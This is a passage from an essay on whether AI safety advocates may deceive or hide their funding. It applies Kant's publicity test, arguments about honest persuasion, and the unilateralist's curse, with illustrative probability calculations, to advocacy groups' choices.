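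Even if Sidgwick is right in principle, his argument does little to help an advocate. He had in mind enlightened people who could reasonably expect secrecy. But anyone can read the utility's records, and anyone who lies for a cause is likely to think she is one of the enlightened. In the earlier example of tempting deceptions, an advocate with a stake in the answer approved five harmful deceptions for every good one.

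Defending secret exceptions in public can also make a person's other statements harder to trust. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan says an interview about the 2010 paper confirmed his suspicion that Singer tells donors morality requires less of them than he really believes it does. Singer can't easily clear himself by denying this, because someone following the doctrine would deny it too. An AI safety advocate who endorsed secret exceptions would have the same problem whenever she gave her estimate of the risk.

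### Testing a plan by imagining it public

Immanuel Kant proposed a test in 1795 that rules out what Sidgwick allowed. Under this test, a political act that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it would no longer work once made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) notes that Kant meant the test only to identify wrong acts, so an act that passes may still be wrong for other reasons.

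Suppose three AI safety groups fund a new organization called Parents for Safer Chatbots and tell its staff never to mention where the money comes from. The staff tell state legislators that chatbots harm teenagers, which they believe, and ask for a law that makes companies test their models. The groups want the law because the tests would also detect systems that evade human control.

The groups could state the principle behind this plan as "We hide who pays for a campaign so that legislators will think parents started it." They couldn't announce that without ruining the plan, so it fails Kant's test. But they could also state it as "We give money to people who want the same law for other reasons", which they could announce without harm. Kant never explained how general the wording should be. If it must be very specific, even a surprise police raid would fail, since the police can't publish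 the date, though they can tell everyone that they carry out surprise raids.

The test works better if the wording has to include whatever the plan must keep secret to work. A raid depends on criminals not knowing the date, and a reasonable public would accept that. The parents' campaign depends on legislators not knowing who is paying for it, and most legislators would object because they would want that information when judging how well the campaign reflects parents' views.

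Lawful privacy is less clear. A donor who works for an AI company might fear losing her job, so the campaign could announce, "We keep donors' names private if they might face retaliation." American agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The public doesn't learn the secret but knows that such secrets exist and can argue about when to allow them. The policy passes the test, but that doesn't settle how much money may come from unnamed donors. If they supply three quarters of the money, as an undisclosed group of donors did for Public First's Democratic super PAC, legislators still can't tell whose campaign it is.

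A hostile audience is a harder case. Suppose the committee chair despises effective altruists and would kill a bill without reading it if they supported it. Publicity would ruin the plan, but only because of his prejudice. The philosopher David Luban suggested that being ruined by publicity counts against a plan only if the people who would frustrate it have at least partly good reasons. The three groups would then have to decide whether the chair's hostility is justified, and they are badly placed to judge. Oliver Habryka and the people in Washington who hid their ties to effective altruism disagreed about this question.

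The test is also too easy on powerful people. Kant argued that a ruler with irresistible power could announce that he would execute rebels, because the announcement wouldn't weaken him. A rich super PAC can similarly announce that it will spend millions against any legislator who regulates AI, and the threat works better if everyone hears it.

### Methods that favor the side that is right

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story in *AI 2027*, gave a reason for honesty that applies even when a lie wouldn't be caught. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, a 2017 post on his blog, he called violence and clever rhetoric symmetric weapons because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right, and careful argument an asymmetric weapon because it works at least slightly better for people who are right. A side that relies on symmetric weapons wins only when it has more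 force or better speakers. Alexander admitted that careful argument is slow and works mostly on people already willing to listen.

If advocates can stop a data center with a false claim about water, the company can get one built with a false claim about jobs, and it can probably afford more advertising. Advocates may also be mistaken about a law they support. If they argue for it honestly, people who see the mistake have a chance to stop them.

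The usual reply is that if only one side gives up dishonest methods, it will lose. Alexander had discussed this in 2014, when a critic named Andrew Cord argued that people in a war for survival use every weapon they have because they expect the enemy to do the same. Suppose the side that is right wins 60 percent of contests if both sides are honest, 50 percent if both lie, 40 percent if only its opponents lie, and 70 percent if only it lies. Lying then raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, whatever its opponents do.

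Alexander answered that people have escaped such traps by agreeing on rules that bind both sides, as rival religions did when they stopped fighting wars. An agreement about lying may be harder to reach. In the example, the side that is wrong wins 40 percent of honest contests and 50 percent of dishonest ones, so it would refuse the agreement if it knew it was wrong. It might still accept, because most people believe they are right. The two networks of AI super PACs have reached no such agreement.

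Cord's argument is therefore strong for a single contest but weaker if the sides will meet again. Suppose a lie gains a side a tenth of a victory on average, but getting caught lowers its chance of winning each of its next five contests by 15 percentage points. Getting caught then loses it three quarters of a victory on average, so lying increases its expected victories only if the chance of getting caught is below about 13 percent. These numbers are invented, and the penalty may not be the same for everyone. A company that people already expect to exaggerate has less trust to lose than an advocate who asks them to believe in a danger they can't check.

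She may also lose supporters without finding out. *Deep honesty* argues that capable people are especially likely to notice a disingenuous pitch and have almost no reason to tell the speaker. They don't join, and she concludes that the pitch is working.

### When any one group can act for all

One group's lie can damage every group's credibility, but each group usually decides alone what to say. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied such decisions in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The "curse" is that when any one of several people can take an action alone, and each relies on their own estimate of its value, the action will happen more often than it should.

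Suppose ten groups are each considering the same harmful act, such as publishing an exaggerated warning, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. Each then has a 90 percent chance of holding back. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

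or about 65 percent. With twenty groups it would be 88 percent. To bring the figure for ten groups down to 10 percent, each group would have to be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

This can happen even if no group is selfish or careless. The group that acts is usually the one with the most optimistic estimate, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. The 65 percent figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten always erred together, it would be 10 percent. AI safety groups share funders, friends and a forum, so the true figure is probably in between. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, consulting one another also protects them less.

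Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested three remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can lower its own estimate because others with similar information are holding back. Or each can follow a collective decision, such as a vote, even if it disagrees.

Deference can also prevent a needed warning from being published. Suppose publishing a warning would do good, but each of the ten groups has only a 30 percent chance of recognizing this. The table compares three rules, again assuming the groups judge independently.

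| Rule | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the justified warning goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 65% | 97% |
| At least two groups must be in favor | 26% | 85% |
| At least six groups must be in favor | about 0.01% | 5% |

A majority vote almost eliminates the harmful act, but it also stops the warning 19 times out of 20. Requiring one other group to agree prevents more than half of the harmful acts and still lets most of the warnings through. The exact figures depend on the invented probabilities. A group that wants to act will be tempted to consult its closest friends, but it should ask someone who is likely to disagree and who, like Arnold's watchdogs for political candidates, has no part in the campaign.

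The open letter of March 2023 shows the danger of too much deference. A senior figure in AI governance reportedly warned against the letter, and that warning now seems wrong. If the Future of Life Institute had needed approval from most people in the field, it might never have published the letter. Giving every group a veto would be even more restrictive than requiring a majority. If each of ten groups independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good statement, and any one of them could block it, the statement would go ahead only about 35 percent of the time.

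How much a group should defer also depends on what it can undo. It can't fully take back an exaggeration, but it can publish a delayed warning next month, unless the decision it hoped to influence comes first. So the community has a stronger claim to restrain a member who wants to exaggerate than one who wants to say what she honestly believes.

But a collective decision can't make a deception honest. If all ten groups voted to repeat the false claim about the wells, the town would be just as misled, and its residents would have had no vote. Voting is better suited to honest choices that affect everyone, such as whether to release a letter before or after an election.

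### Candid groups and diplomatic groups

Groups could divide the work instead of agreeing on one approach. ControlAI tells lawmakers about the risk of extinction at the first meeting, while another group might help congressional staff write rules for testing models and mention extinction only if asked. Each could reach people who wouldn't listen to the other.

A split between candid and diplomatic groups misleads nobody if the groups really disagree. If Ryan Greenblatt recommends well-designed scaling policies and Nate Soares recommends a halt, an official who hears both learns what each of them thinks. The split becomes misleading if the diplomatic group privately agrees with the candid one and leaves it to take the criticism. The official will then think that most experts reject the alarming view, when some of them hold it but prefer not to say so. Leahy and Alfour had complained about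 this.

The public may not distinguish between the groups. The protest experiments in which radical tactics helped a moderate group described the two groups separately, but opponents of AI regulation have good reason to treat them as one. Scientists who had nothing to do with *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden still lost some trust because of it. A diplomatic group may be blamed for a candid group's mistakes, and the candid group will suffer if a reporter finds that the diplomatic group was hiding something.

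Open disagreement helps people tell the groups apart. Buck Shlegeris's mixed review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, showed readers where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares. This works only if the disagreement is real. Two groups that staged a quarrel to make one of them look reasonable would fail Kant's test, because they could never announce what they were doing.

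A diplomatic group can specialize without hiding anything. Its staff could start a meeting by saying, "We work on testing rules. Some of us also think AI could kill everyone, and we can put you in touch with people who work on that." This takes about ten seconds and leaves the rest of a fifteen-minute meeting for testing. Some offices may take the group less seriously, but an official who later reads about these views in a newspaper will already have heard them from the staff.
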